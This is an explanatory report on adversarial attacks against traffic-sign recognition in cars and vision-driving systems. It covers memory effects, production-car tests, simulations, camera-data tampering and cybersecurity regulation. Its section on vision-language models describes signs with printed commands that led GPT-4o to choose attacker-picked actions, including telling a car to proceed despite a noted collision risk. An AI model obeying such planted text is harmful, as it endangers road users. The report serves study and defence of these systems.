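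UC Irvine's press release (2025) says Wang and colleagues showed for the first time that stickers on stop or speed limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. Morgulis and colleagues had already fooled production cars with altered speed limit signs, as had McAfee. In Wang and colleagues' own car tests, none of the attacks on speed limit signs worked.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

To test whether cars store signs in memory, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did.

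This spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because the car needs to recognise a sign only once. Researchers usually report the average share of frames in which an attack works, which can be very misleading. For example, an attack that always works in the nearer half of the approach and never in the farther half has an average of 50%. An appearing attack with this pattern always succeeds, but a hiding attack always fails because the car has already stored the real sign.

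Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. They divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate in each:

SysHA = Π hᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ)^(m/n)

- **SysHA** and **SysAA** are the chances that a hiding attack and an appearing attack succeed over the whole approach.
- **hᵢ** is the share of frames in stretch i in which the hiding attack works, and **aᵢ** is the same share for the appearing attack.
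- **m** is the number of separate chances the car has to memorise a sign. It equals d/(v·t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign.

The first formula multiplies the success rates because the attack has to hide the sign every time. The second multiplies the failure rates to get the chance that the false sign never registers, then subtracts the result from 1. If the two attacks have equal rates, the appearing attack is always at least as likely to succeed, because succeeding every time also counts as succeeding at least once. With five chances and a 50% rate on each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%.

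The researchers applied the formulas to printed stop signs they had filmed from up to 30 metres away. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack, full knowledge of the network | Average share of frames | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and this poor performance at close range explains much of the drop. When the researchers tried the attacks on six other networks, the average fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% of approaches. SIB also has an appearing version, whose success rate, calculated with the formula, is 87.6% on the network it was made for and 64.2% on others.

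These percentages depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parking test shows that one second is enough, but a shorter time might be too. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second.

Memory alone also cannot explain the car results. All six attacks on C1's stop sign function failed even though C1 has no such memory, while two attacks succeeded on C2, which has one. Wang and colleagues call memorization one potential major factor. In their small sample, the difference between the cars' networks and the substitutes probably mattered at least as much.

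### A 5% error rate over 40 frames

A simpler calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a car records 40 frames as it approaches a sign, the errors in different frames are independent, and a single detection is enough for the car to store a sign. If a hiding attack works in 95% of frames, the car still detects the sign in 5%. The chance that it misses the sign in all 40 frames is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

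The attack hides the sign for the whole approach only about 13% of the time. If an appearing attack works in just 5% of frames, the chance that the car registers the false sign at least once is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Neighbouring frames show the sign from almost the same distance and in the same light, so real frames are not independent. If the errors came in blocks of ten frames, the car would have only four independent chances. The hiding attack would then succeed about 81% of the time and the appearing attack about 19%.

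A manufacturer can get a similar result by requiring more evidence before the car stores a sign, such as detection in two consecutive frames. If the frames are independent, the appearing attack would then succeed about 9% of the time. However, the stricter rule would also make real signs easier to hide, raising the hiding attack's success rate to about 91%.

### Why a targeted swap is harder

To replace a stop sign with "speed limit 80", an attacker has to suppress the true sign and insert the false one. Let a be the chance that the car reads the false sign in a given frame, and b the chance that it reads the true one. In the remaining frames it reads neither. If the car stores every sign it detects, the chance that it ends up with only the false sign after N independent frames is

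P = (1 − b)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that the car never reads the true sign. The second subtracts the chance that it reads nothing during the approach. The table gives the results for 40 frames. Its last column assumes instead that the car keeps only its first or last reading, which makes the chance close to a/(a + b).

| Frames with the false sign | Frames with the true sign | Car stores every sign | Car keeps one reading |
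|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 13% | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 13% | 80% |
| 20% | 1% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 96% | 99.5% |

If the car stores every sign, the attacker gains almost nothing by showing the false sign in more frames. Raising that share from 20% to 95% leaves the attack succeeding on 13% of approaches, because the car still reads the true sign in 5% of frames. To succeed on 90% of approaches, the attacker would have to keep that figure below about 0.3%. A targeted success rate of 95% per frame would be excellent in most experiments but is far too low here.

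If the car keeps only one reading, the outcome depends on where along the approach the attack works. Wang and colleagues point out that a car that never replaces a stored sign would follow its first reading, made from far away. Faint printed patterns are weakest at that distance. If newer readings replace older ones, the car would show the speed limit it read closest to the sign, where the spinning infrared display often failed.

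If a car misreads a stop sign as a speed limit, the driver might see the true and false signs together or in alternation. Because a stop sign and a speed limit can both apply, the car could also store both, show the stop sign on the approach, and display the false limit after passing it. A swap between two speed limits is simpler, since only one can apply. Morgulis and colleagues and McAfee have demonstrated this kind of swap on production cars, and no one has demonstrated any other kind on one.

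Nobody has published a test of which rule cars follow. Wang and colleagues left misclassification attacks to a separate study because testing them would require a new method. A speed limit map could add another check, but the manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 brands the researchers looked up mention only a camera.

### DiffSign on two production cars

Wang and colleagues calculated how well appearing attacks would work on cars that memorize signs, but did not test these attacks on the cars. In the press release, lead author Ningfei Wang said that memorization makes spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". Ma and colleagues tested false signs on cars in November 2025, using the AI-generated DiffSign posters.

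The researchers used two cars from leading brands, which they do not name. One car could not read stop signs, so the main target was a 5 km/h speed limit. On the other car, they tried a "children crossing" sign. They placed the posters directly in front of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, while a person in the back seat watched the displays. After each drive, they moved the car away from the site to make sure its memory was clear.

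The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of the drives. With ten drives per arrangement, this probably means a single failure in 30 or 40 drives. The result fits the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks but doesn't prove it, since the posters also fooled research detectors that have no memory. It does show that the posters could make two current cars display a sign that was not there, without access to the cars' software.

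DiffSign's posters are separate pictures rather than faint changes to real signs, although the paper's introduction describes attacks of this type as imperceptible. Most people do not recognise the posters as signs. In the survey of 121 people, 21% took the DiffSign picture for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought the picture likely to appear in daily life, but this was higher than the 12% for SIB and 14% for FTE.

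The participants judged pictures rather than objects beside a road, so their answers are weak evidence of whether a passing driver would notice the poster. A driver would almost certainly notice a 60 cm panda or piece of street art, but may have no reason to connect it with the speed limit shown on the dashboard.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues explored why people and detectors disagree. They generated stop signs without the usual shape, colour, text or central pattern and showed them to 100 people. When only the text was missing, 19% of people recognised a stop sign, the lowest rate for any single missing feature. The detector still found a stop sign in 82% of those images, but its rate fell to 62% without the usual shape and 69% without the usual colour. People apparently depend most on the word, while the detector depends more on shape and colour.

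Ma and colleagues suggest making detectors give more weight to text. In their tests on a research detector, existing defences did not solve the problem. Of three programs that search for adversarial patches, the one that blocked the most attacks still let 44% through and cut detection of genuine signs to 4%. The one that least affected detection kept it at 97% but let 83% of attacks through.

### Newer work and the missing test

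As of October 2026, DiffSign appears to be the newest published attack on sign recognition in production cars. More recent attacks, including the infrared display of Kühr and colleagues and the edge patches in *The Outline of Deception*, have mostly been tested on research systems. Automotive Testing Technology International describes AdvWT, a method that makes signs look naturally damaged. The altered signs fooled small research networks almost every time, and 32 participants rated them about as natural as photographs of real damage. The changes are again visible but inconspicuous.

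Another new attack exploits a driving model's ability to follow written language by printing commands on signs. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked with nothing but ink and paper* (2026) reports that a sign reading "Proceed" could direct a model through a crosswalk with pedestrians. The researchers used simulations and a miniature car. Anyone can read the sign, so this attack is not near-invisible.

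No one appears to have published a test of a near-imperceptible change to a traffic sign on a production car. The grey patterns of Morgulis and colleagues and McAfee's tape come closest, but people can see both. Faint prints have worked poorly against research networks, which suggests that such an attack would be difficult, and it would be harder still if the car's memory stores every sign. But C2 was easier to fool than tests on research networks had suggested, so laboratory results cannot establish how a particular car would respond.

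### What manufacturers have said and done

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings roughly three months before publishing. Both companies expressed interest and thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said its newer versions handled such cases, which agrees with McAfee's brief test. Cars with the older camera stayed on the road, and McAfee expected the new one to take quite some time to become common.

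Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars. They do not describe any repair, and neither the study nor the press release includes a public response from a manufacturer. Ma and colleagues also concealed the brands they tested for reasons of responsible disclosure, the practice of warning a manufacturer before making a weakness public.

Keeping the car models anonymous gives manufacturers time to correct a fault without helping attackers find it. It also prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same model or checking whether an update has fixed the problem. The owner of a 2023 Camry or Model 3 cannot tell from the study whether the car is C2, is one of the three that resisted every attack, or is the model that the researchers never tested.

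## From a misread sign to a driving hazard

In tests on commercial cars, researchers mostly recorded what the dashboard showed. A wrong symbol there harms nobody by itself. Before it can lead to a crash, five conditions have to hold:

1. The error lasts long enough to affect the car's decision.
2. No map or fixed rule overrules it.
3. The planner, the software that chooses the car's speed and path, acts on it.
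4. The car's other sensors do not prevent the collision.
5. No driver intervenes in time.

There also has to be something to hit, since a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction does no damage.

Crashes should therefore be much rarer than misreadings. If each condition held in half of the cases that met the previous ones, only about 3% of misreadings (0.5⁵) would meet all five. The actual proportions differ between cars, and an attacker can raise them by choosing the place and time, such as a busy junction at dusk.

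### Four uses of a sign reading

The conditions that matter most depend on what the car does with the signs it reads.

| Vehicle function | Possible effect of reading a stop sign as "speed limit 80" | What can still prevent a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Warning display | The dashboard shows the wrong symbol | The driver, who is in control and can see the sign |
| Speed assistance | The cruise control or speed limiter also adopts the false limit | The driver, who still watches for junctions |
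| Supervised automation | The car drives through the junction and speeds up | Emergency braking and a driver who is watching but not driving |
| Driverless service | The same, if no other check stops it | Maps, other sensors and the planner's own rules |

If the car only displays the sign as a warning, an error can mislead only a driver who trusts the dashboard more than the road. Speed assistance can act on a false limit, as in McAfee's test, where the cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph until the driver braked. Ordinary cars may not check the sign against a map, since the manuals and websites of most brands mention only a camera for reading signs. Driverless cars have more checks. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) write in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu's Apollo all combine cameras with laser scanners.

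A misread speed limit can make a crash much worse. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car has about seven times as much at 80 km/h as at 30 km/h ((80/30)² ≈ 7.1). It also takes longer to stop. With one second of reaction time and hard braking at 8 m/s², a car stops within 13 metres from 30 km/h but needs 53 metres from 80 km/h, including 22 metres travelled before the driver begins to brake.

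However, the car needs time to reach that speed. Accelerating from 30 to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 7 seconds and 106 metres. If the driver brakes after 2.5 seconds, the car has reached 48 km/h and has about two and a half times its original kinetic energy. A false limit is therefore most dangerous if it persists and the driver responds slowly, whereas a missed stop sign can cause a collision within seconds without the car speeding up.

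### How long a stop sign has to stay hidden

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published hiding attacks would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. Lead author Ningfei Wang later led the test of four commercial cars.

The researchers put printed stop signs beside a road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They ran the video through four detectors and calculated how often each one found the sign in each stretch of the approach. They then drove a virtual car towards a stop sign in the SVL simulator and deleted the sign from the detector's output at the rates measured for each distance. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames at a certain distance, they deleted it from a random 60% of the simulated frames there.

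The virtual car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in ordinary cars. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning the car's braking changed what it detected next. The researchers ran ten drives at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph.

In tests of five combinations of attack and detector, the attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, yet the car stopped on every drive. It needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. The SIB attack hid the sign from the YOLO v3 detector in most frames beyond 20 metres, but YOLO v3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker picked up the sign, and the car braked in time.

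This result depends on how hard the car brakes. The stopping distances in the paper correspond to about 6 m/s², which is firm braking. The researchers also tested gentler braking of 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph. In that test, the FTE attack made the car run the sign on 20% of drives with Apollo's tracker settings and on 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. A car that brakes gently is easier to fool because it has to recognise the sign from farther away. Braking gently from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, and at that distance the attack hid the sign almost completely.

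Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. They called the method SysAdv. Earlier attackers had prepared their patterns for all sizes of sign equally, but a car does not record all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D is s = f·L/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car drives at a constant speed v and records η frames per second, the number of frames for each pixel of width is

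η·f·L / (v·s²)

The camera thus records four times as many frames per pixel of width when the sign is 30 pixels wide as when it is 60. The researchers gave smaller sizes proportionally more weight and ignored distances too short for the car to stop.

| Attack and detector | Frames hidden, original | Car ran the sign, original | Frames hidden, redesigned | Car ran the sign, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
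| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

The average for the redesigned attacks is about 70%. The 10% figure required a further adjustment to the attack. The researchers left out speeds at which the car sometimes ran even a clean sign, though another table in the paper says the car ran clean signs 0% of the time at every speed.

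Hiding the sign in 71.2% of frames thus achieved nothing in one case, while hiding it in 70.4% was enough on every drive at 30 mph in another.

All these patches were plainly visible. The virtual car's tracker also dropped a sign that had gone undetected for long enough, whereas three of the four commercial cars kept signs in memory until they had passed them, so the 70% figure is not an estimate for those cars. The simulation covered only attacks that hide a sign. A targeted misreading, which also gives the car a false speed limit, would need a separate simulation.

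A more recent paper, *AdROD* (2026), proposes a defence against SysAdv patches and tests it in CARLA, another driving simulator. The paper distinguishes a safe stop, a marginal stop on or slightly beyond the line, and a missed stop. One version of the defence has to track the sign before it can help, and at high speed the camera recorded too few frames for tracking. At 20 frames per second, a car that starts 40 metres away gets 96 frames of the sign at 30 km/h but only 48 at 60 km/h. Higher speed therefore hinders both the defence and the original sign reader.

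### Maps and rules that overrule the camera

A map can catch a false reading only if the car can determine which source is correct. Suppose the map gives a limit of 30 km/h and the camera reads 80 km/h. Someone may have altered the sign, or the limit may have changed since the last map update. A car that always uses the lower value will not speed up, but it will drive too slowly after a real increase in the limit. The same rule makes a false limit of 5 km/h more dangerous, because the car would brake for it in fast traffic.

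A map protects a car better against attacks that hide a stop sign than against attacks that make a false one appear. If the map contains the sign, the car can stop even when its camera system misreads the sign. But the car cannot ignore every stop sign missing from its map, because road workers put up temporary ones.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence, although the attacks targeted steering and braking rather than sign reading. The researchers tested three complete driving programs, NEAT, TCP and Rails, from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew each program's image network but could not change its other parts. The researchers placed calculated patches in the simulated scene and left the programs as submitted.

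Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three programs. A patch of random noise had no effect on TCP, nor did one calculated without accounting for the simulator's lighting.

Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane made the networks predict the wrong direction, but the cars stayed on course with both programs that the researchers describe in detail, TCP and NEAT. Both programs have a rule that compares the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route and steers towards that point if they are too far apart. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT still followed the road without its rule, probably because its steering controller smoothed out the error. The researchers calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

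The study covered only two places in one town, and the researchers had turned off realistic lighting on the patches. Even so, it demonstrates that a network can produce the output the attacker intended while the car does something else. It also suggests why false stops are harder to prevent. The route determines where the car should go, but stopping is usually the right response to a stop signal.

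Newer planners calculate a path directly from camera images, which leaves fewer separate steps to check. *Off the Rails* (2026) uses recorded drives to test patches on four of these planners, though the patches do not imitate or alter traffic signs. On one recording, the attack counted as successful against all four planners, but the collision rate for the two most affected rose only from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture left the collision rates unchanged. The collision rates reported for this recording are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 test scenes.

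### What the other sensors can catch

A laser scanner cannot read a stop sign, but it can still detect a lorry crossing the junction when the car misreads the sign, because a flat pattern changes the sign's colours and not the shape of anything on the road. For a crash to happen, the other sensors must fail for some other reason or detect the lorry too late for the car to stop.

Emergency braking is another safeguard, but it works best for obstacles directly ahead, and a car coming from the side may appear very late. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency braking of popular models failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

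They also showed that one object can evade detection by a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. They designed a slightly deformed traffic cone that looked worn or broken. In a simulator, an Apollo car hit this cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal one. A 3D-printed version of one of their objects went undetected in 107 of 108 frames from a real laser scanner. The attacker needed full knowledge of the software that combines the sensors and had to change the object's shape, which a print on a traffic sign does not do. The result limits how much a second sensor can be relied on, but it does not make altered signs more dangerous.

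### Altering the camera data inside the car

An attacker with access to the car's software can alter each image after the camera records it, so the changes can be as faint as those in digital experiments.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on OpenPilot. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, so the attack altered the image of that vehicle rather than a traffic sign. The attack software made small changes to the vehicle's image in every frame, and OpenPilot's network overestimated the distance. No pixel value changed by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4 steps out of 255.

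In 1,000 simulated drives, the car approached a slower one from 75 metres away at 60 mph. Without safeguards, the attack caused a crash every time, while random noise in the same part of the image caused crashes in 0.7% of drives. The researchers then added emergency braking, limits on acceleration and a simulated driver. The attack still succeeded on 82.6% of drives when emergency braking was off or relied on the altered images, and on 48.7% when the braking system had its own camera.

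The simulated driver reacted 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem, and was assumed to notice the altered image only if the average change exceeded 15%. The success rate depended heavily on this assumption, falling to 20.4% with a threshold of 1% and to zero with a threshold of 0.5%.

Zhou and colleagues tested what people notice by asking 30 participants to sit in the driver's seat of a parked car and watch recorded drives on its monitor. Nobody wanted to take over during the videos with the two faintest versions of the attack, and fewer than 20% did when they saw enlarged still images. More than 75% noticed the random noise, and 80% would have taken over after seeing a picture of an earlier attack, which used a large printed patch on the back of a lorry.

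The experiment is good evidence that the altered images look normal on a small screen. It cannot show whether drivers would prevent the crash, because the car never moved and the participants never felt it accelerate. On the road, drivers look mainly through the windshield, and the attack doesn't change what they see there.

The researchers also tried the attack on a real Lexus. They built a dummy car from plastic pipe, put a photograph of a car's rear on it and moved it with two small robots. Without the attack, the Lexus followed the dummy at about 5 mph. With the attack, it hit the dummy even though emergency braking had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers assume a driver needs.

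To get this access, an attacker could compromise a software update, steal login details or connect a device to the car's internal network. A compromised update could reach many cars at once. But the same access often allows more direct attacks, such as sending false acceleration commands. When Zhou and colleagues tested such commands with emergency braking off, they caused crashes on 81.9% of drives, about as often as the altered images did. With emergency braking on, the rate fell to 20.3%, because the braking system still had correct images and intervened. The main advantage of the faint changes was therefore that they deceived the emergency braking as well as the cruise control.

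An attacker with this access has little reason to target a traffic sign. A false distance to the car ahead leads to a collision more directly than a false speed limit, which a driver or a map may correct. An attacker might still choose a sign because misreading one looks like an ordinary recognition error in the car's records.

Attackers may not need to calculate a new perturbation for each frame. *UniAda* (2026) presents a single perturbation, described as imperceptible to the human eye, that works on many images and alters both steering and acceleration in three driving networks. It caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than those caused by the closest earlier method.

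### Readable signs and vision-language models

Vision-language models resisted faint perturbations better than conventional networks in one of the digital experiments, but they can also obey commands printed on signs.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to suggest short commands for a sign, then searched for the wording and colours that worked best. They needed only the target model's answers and knowledge of its task and instructions. In their driving test, the model answered a series of questions about street photographs and then chose an action, such as braking or turning left. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of cases with the sign in the picture and in 6.2% without it.

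The same signs worked equally well in photographs that the researchers had not used to design them, succeeding in 81.9% of cases. InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's action in 51.3% of these new photographs, but it also did so in 33.1% without any sign. Both models date from 2024, so the rates may differ for current models.

These figures are based on answers about still images, and the tests involved no driving. The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car with another robot blocking its way, and again scored the answers on photographs. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and in 92.5% when it was beside that robot. In one answer, the model noted that moving forward might cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

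The only closed-loop test involved a simulated drone that had to choose between two roofs. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear one. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the roof with debris, it landed there in 92% of runs.

The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. When the goal was to make GPT-4o proceed, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours worked in 66.2% of cases, while signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked in 58.3%. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the success rate to 84.2%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples, so an attacker could pick a language that most passers-by cannot read.

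A separate emergency brake or a fixed rule against entering an occupied crossing could still stop the car, but the experiments included neither. Ignoring all written text would remove the weakness, but a car sometimes has to obey a handwritten sign or a worker directing traffic. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation.

### Whether invisibility makes an attack worse

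Invisible attacks may be dangerous partly because they last longer. A road authority may soon replace a defaced sign, while a change that nobody notices could stay in place for months. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here measured how long an altered sign stays in place on a public road.

An invisible change also gives a supervising driver no visual warning. Many drivers in the virtual-reality experiment took control at visibly altered stop signs, though some may have reacted to the car's speed. With an invisible change, only the car's behaviour could alert drivers to the problem, but they would still see a normal stop sign and expect the car to brake. If the attacker covers the sign instead, the car cannot detect it and the driver does not know to stop.

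Nobody in a driverless car is watching the signs, so invisibility gives the attacker no advantage during the drive. For this reason, Wong and colleagues did not try to hide their patches.

After a crash, investigators might find nothing wrong with the sign. This is most likely if the attacker used infrared or flickering light, because the lamp can be taken away. Any images the car has saved could still show a purple patch or coloured stripes. A faint print stays on the sign, and investigators could find it by carefully comparing the sign with a new one. If the attacker altered the camera data, the sign is untouched, and investigators would have to look for traces in the software. No experiment described here tested what an investigation would find.

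Anyone can remove a sign, turn it round or put a bag over it without knowing anything about neural networks. These simpler attacks work on every make of car and on human drivers too, which makes them more dangerous to the public than an invisible pattern that fools one network. An invisible attack is more selective because other drivers still obey the sign, and that may suit someone who wants to harm a particular car.

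The stop sign that looked nearly identical to the original worked as an image file but failed completely in print, and the patches that made the simulated car run stop signs were conspicuous. This is the clearest evidence that making changes to a printed sign invisible makes the attack less likely to work, though it would help the attacker avoid discovery. Infrared light largely avoids this trade-off, but only in dim surroundings and with a camera that responds to it.

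### What incident records can show

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. Crash databases and recall records are poorly suited to showing whether anyone has used such attacks to cause harm.

A crash report may state that a car failed to stop but not how its network classified the sign. To confirm an attack, investigators would need the altered sign or the camera images, and would have to rule out glare, dirt and ordinary recognition errors. If the driver brakes in time, there may be no report. Recall records describe product defects, so a recall of cars that run stop signs would probably cite a software fault even if someone had tampered with some of the signs.

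A small number of thorough investigations would not establish how often attacks cause crashes either. Suppose investigators examined 100 relevant crashes closely enough to recognise any attack and found none. At 95% confidence, attacks could still account for up to about 3% of such crashes, because at that rate the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the investigators would recognise only one attack in ten, the upper limit rises to about 30%.

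A lack of recorded attacks would be stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. A printed pattern stays on the sign and can affect every passing car with a similar network, so failures would cluster at one junction, where residents or a manufacturer might notice them. A lamp that someone switches on for a single car would not produce a cluster.

Cars could be vulnerable to these attacks even if none had been recorded. There might be no recorded attacks because few cars act on signs without a driver's help, or because people who want to cause a crash choose an easier way.

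## What vehicle safety and cybersecurity rules require

In the European Union and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Cybersecurity is part of that approval under *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international forum that writes vehicle rules. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne.

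### UN Regulation 155 and its list of threats

Regulation 155 requires every manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding, rating and treating risks. These processes must continue after production ends, for as long as the cars are on the road. An authority certifies the system for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", take measures to protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test those measures. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle.

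An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. None of the entries mentions traffic signs, so fitting attacks on sign recognition into the list takes some interpretation.

| Attack | Closest entries in the list | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Altered camera data | Tampered software updates, malicious messages inside the car, added hardware that intercepts data | Clear |
| Infrared or flickering light | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Plausible, but the entry concerns external connections |
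| Altered sign | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Open to dispute |

The example for the last entry is a magnet that tampers with a sensor on the gearbox. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without damaging it, much as an altered sign changes what a camera captures. However, the entry appears under "physical manipulation of systems", and a road sign is not part of any vehicle system. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A camera is such a component, but a lawyer could argue that a sticker on a sign is not a cyber threat.

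The manufacturer's assessment must go beyond the list and cover "any other relevant risk". Researchers have fooled production cars with altered signs since 2019, so the risk is hard to call irrelevant for a car that acts on the signs it reads. The most reasonable reading is that the manufacturer must assess altered signs but may conclude that the risk is small.

The listed countermeasures suit electronic attacks better than physical ones. The car has to verify that each message is authentic to counter false messages, but a metal sign carries no digital signature. The manufacturer has to secure systems that have remote access to counter interference with sensors, but this would not prevent an attack using a lamp by the road. If a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another. The annex suggests comparing several sources of information to counter falsified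 driving data, and a manufacturer could similarly check signs against a map.

Manufacturers also have to monitor new attacks, keep their risk assessments current and report to the authority at least once a year. Their vehicles must provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. Such data could help investigators after an infrared attack, which leaves no mark on the sign, but the regulation does not explicitly require cars to save camera images. Authorities must keep manufacturers' proprietary information confidential, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a risk assessment covers altered signs.

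Recent changes have not settled the question. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, records a supplement that revised the examples of spoofing, but they still concern electronic messages. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals from April and May 2026 on matters such as add-on equipment and the companies that operate automated vehicles, and none of the summaries mentions signs.

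Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI (2023), wrote that important automotive regulations largely lacked AI-specific features. On its website, BSI illustrates adversarial attacks with sign recognition and counts them among the challenges that AI in automated driving faces beyond the usual IT security issues.

### Three illustrative ratings under ISO/SAE 21434

Regulation 155 does not prescribe a formula for rating risks. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, to rate a threat by its impact and the feasibility of the attack. Impact on safety, finances, vehicle operation or privacy ranges from negligible to severe. For safety, "severe" means life-threatening or fatal injuries.

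One method in the standard rates feasibility by adding up points for five factors:

- **Time** to find the weakness and prepare the attack, from 0 points for up to a day to 19 for more than six months.
- **Expertise**, from 0 for a layperson to 8 for several experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge** of the target, from 0 for public information to 11 for strictly confidential information.
- **Opportunity**, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for access that is difficult to get.
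- **Equipment**, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-built tools.

More points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. The manufacturer then combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5.

The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from a manufacturer or authority. In all three cases, the attacker wants a car under supervised automation to read a stop sign as "speed limit 80" at a busy junction. A crash there could kill someone, so the impact is rated severe.

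| Factor | Faint printed change | Infrared source at the roadside | Altered camera data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge | Confidential: 7 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
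| **Total** | **31** | **21** | **46** |
| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **Low** | **Very low** |

The printed change is easy to install but hard to design, since nobody has shown that one works on a production car. The infrared attack gets fewer points for time because it has worked on research systems with a moving camera. It gets more points for opportunity because it needs dim light. Its rating applies only to cars whose cameras detect infrared light.

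These totals depend heavily on judgement. The step from one month to six months adds 13 points, more than any other step in the scheme. A team that expected to design the printed pattern within a month would get a total of 18, or medium feasibility. If the attacker could rely on a substitute network and public information, the original total would fall from 31 to 24, which changes the feasibility rating from very low to low.

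The ratings can also go out of date suddenly, so the duty to keep the risk assessment current matters a great deal for this kind of attack. If someone published a printable pattern that worked on a particular car, a copycat would need almost no time, expertise or inside knowledge. The total would drop to about 1 point, which would make the feasibility rating high.

Feasibility points also do not measure how many cars an attack can affect. Altering camera data is the hardest of the three attacks, but a compromised software update could do it in many cars at once, while an infrared lamp works at only one junction.

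### Hazards without a fault

A misread sign can be dangerous even without a broken part or an attack. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Low sun or mud on a sign could be what the standard calls a "triggering condition", a circumstance that exposes such a weakness.

Under the standard, manufacturers look for these conditions, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and show by analysis and testing that the car stays within that limit. They test known hazardous situations directly. For unknown ones, they need other evidence, such as long test drives or varied simulations.

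ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. If mud makes a 3 look like an 8, the error falls under this standard, while the same error caused by an attacker's tape falls under ISO/SAE 21434. This division makes sense for assigning work, but if a manufacturer has separate safety and security teams, it could mean that neither team handles altered signs.

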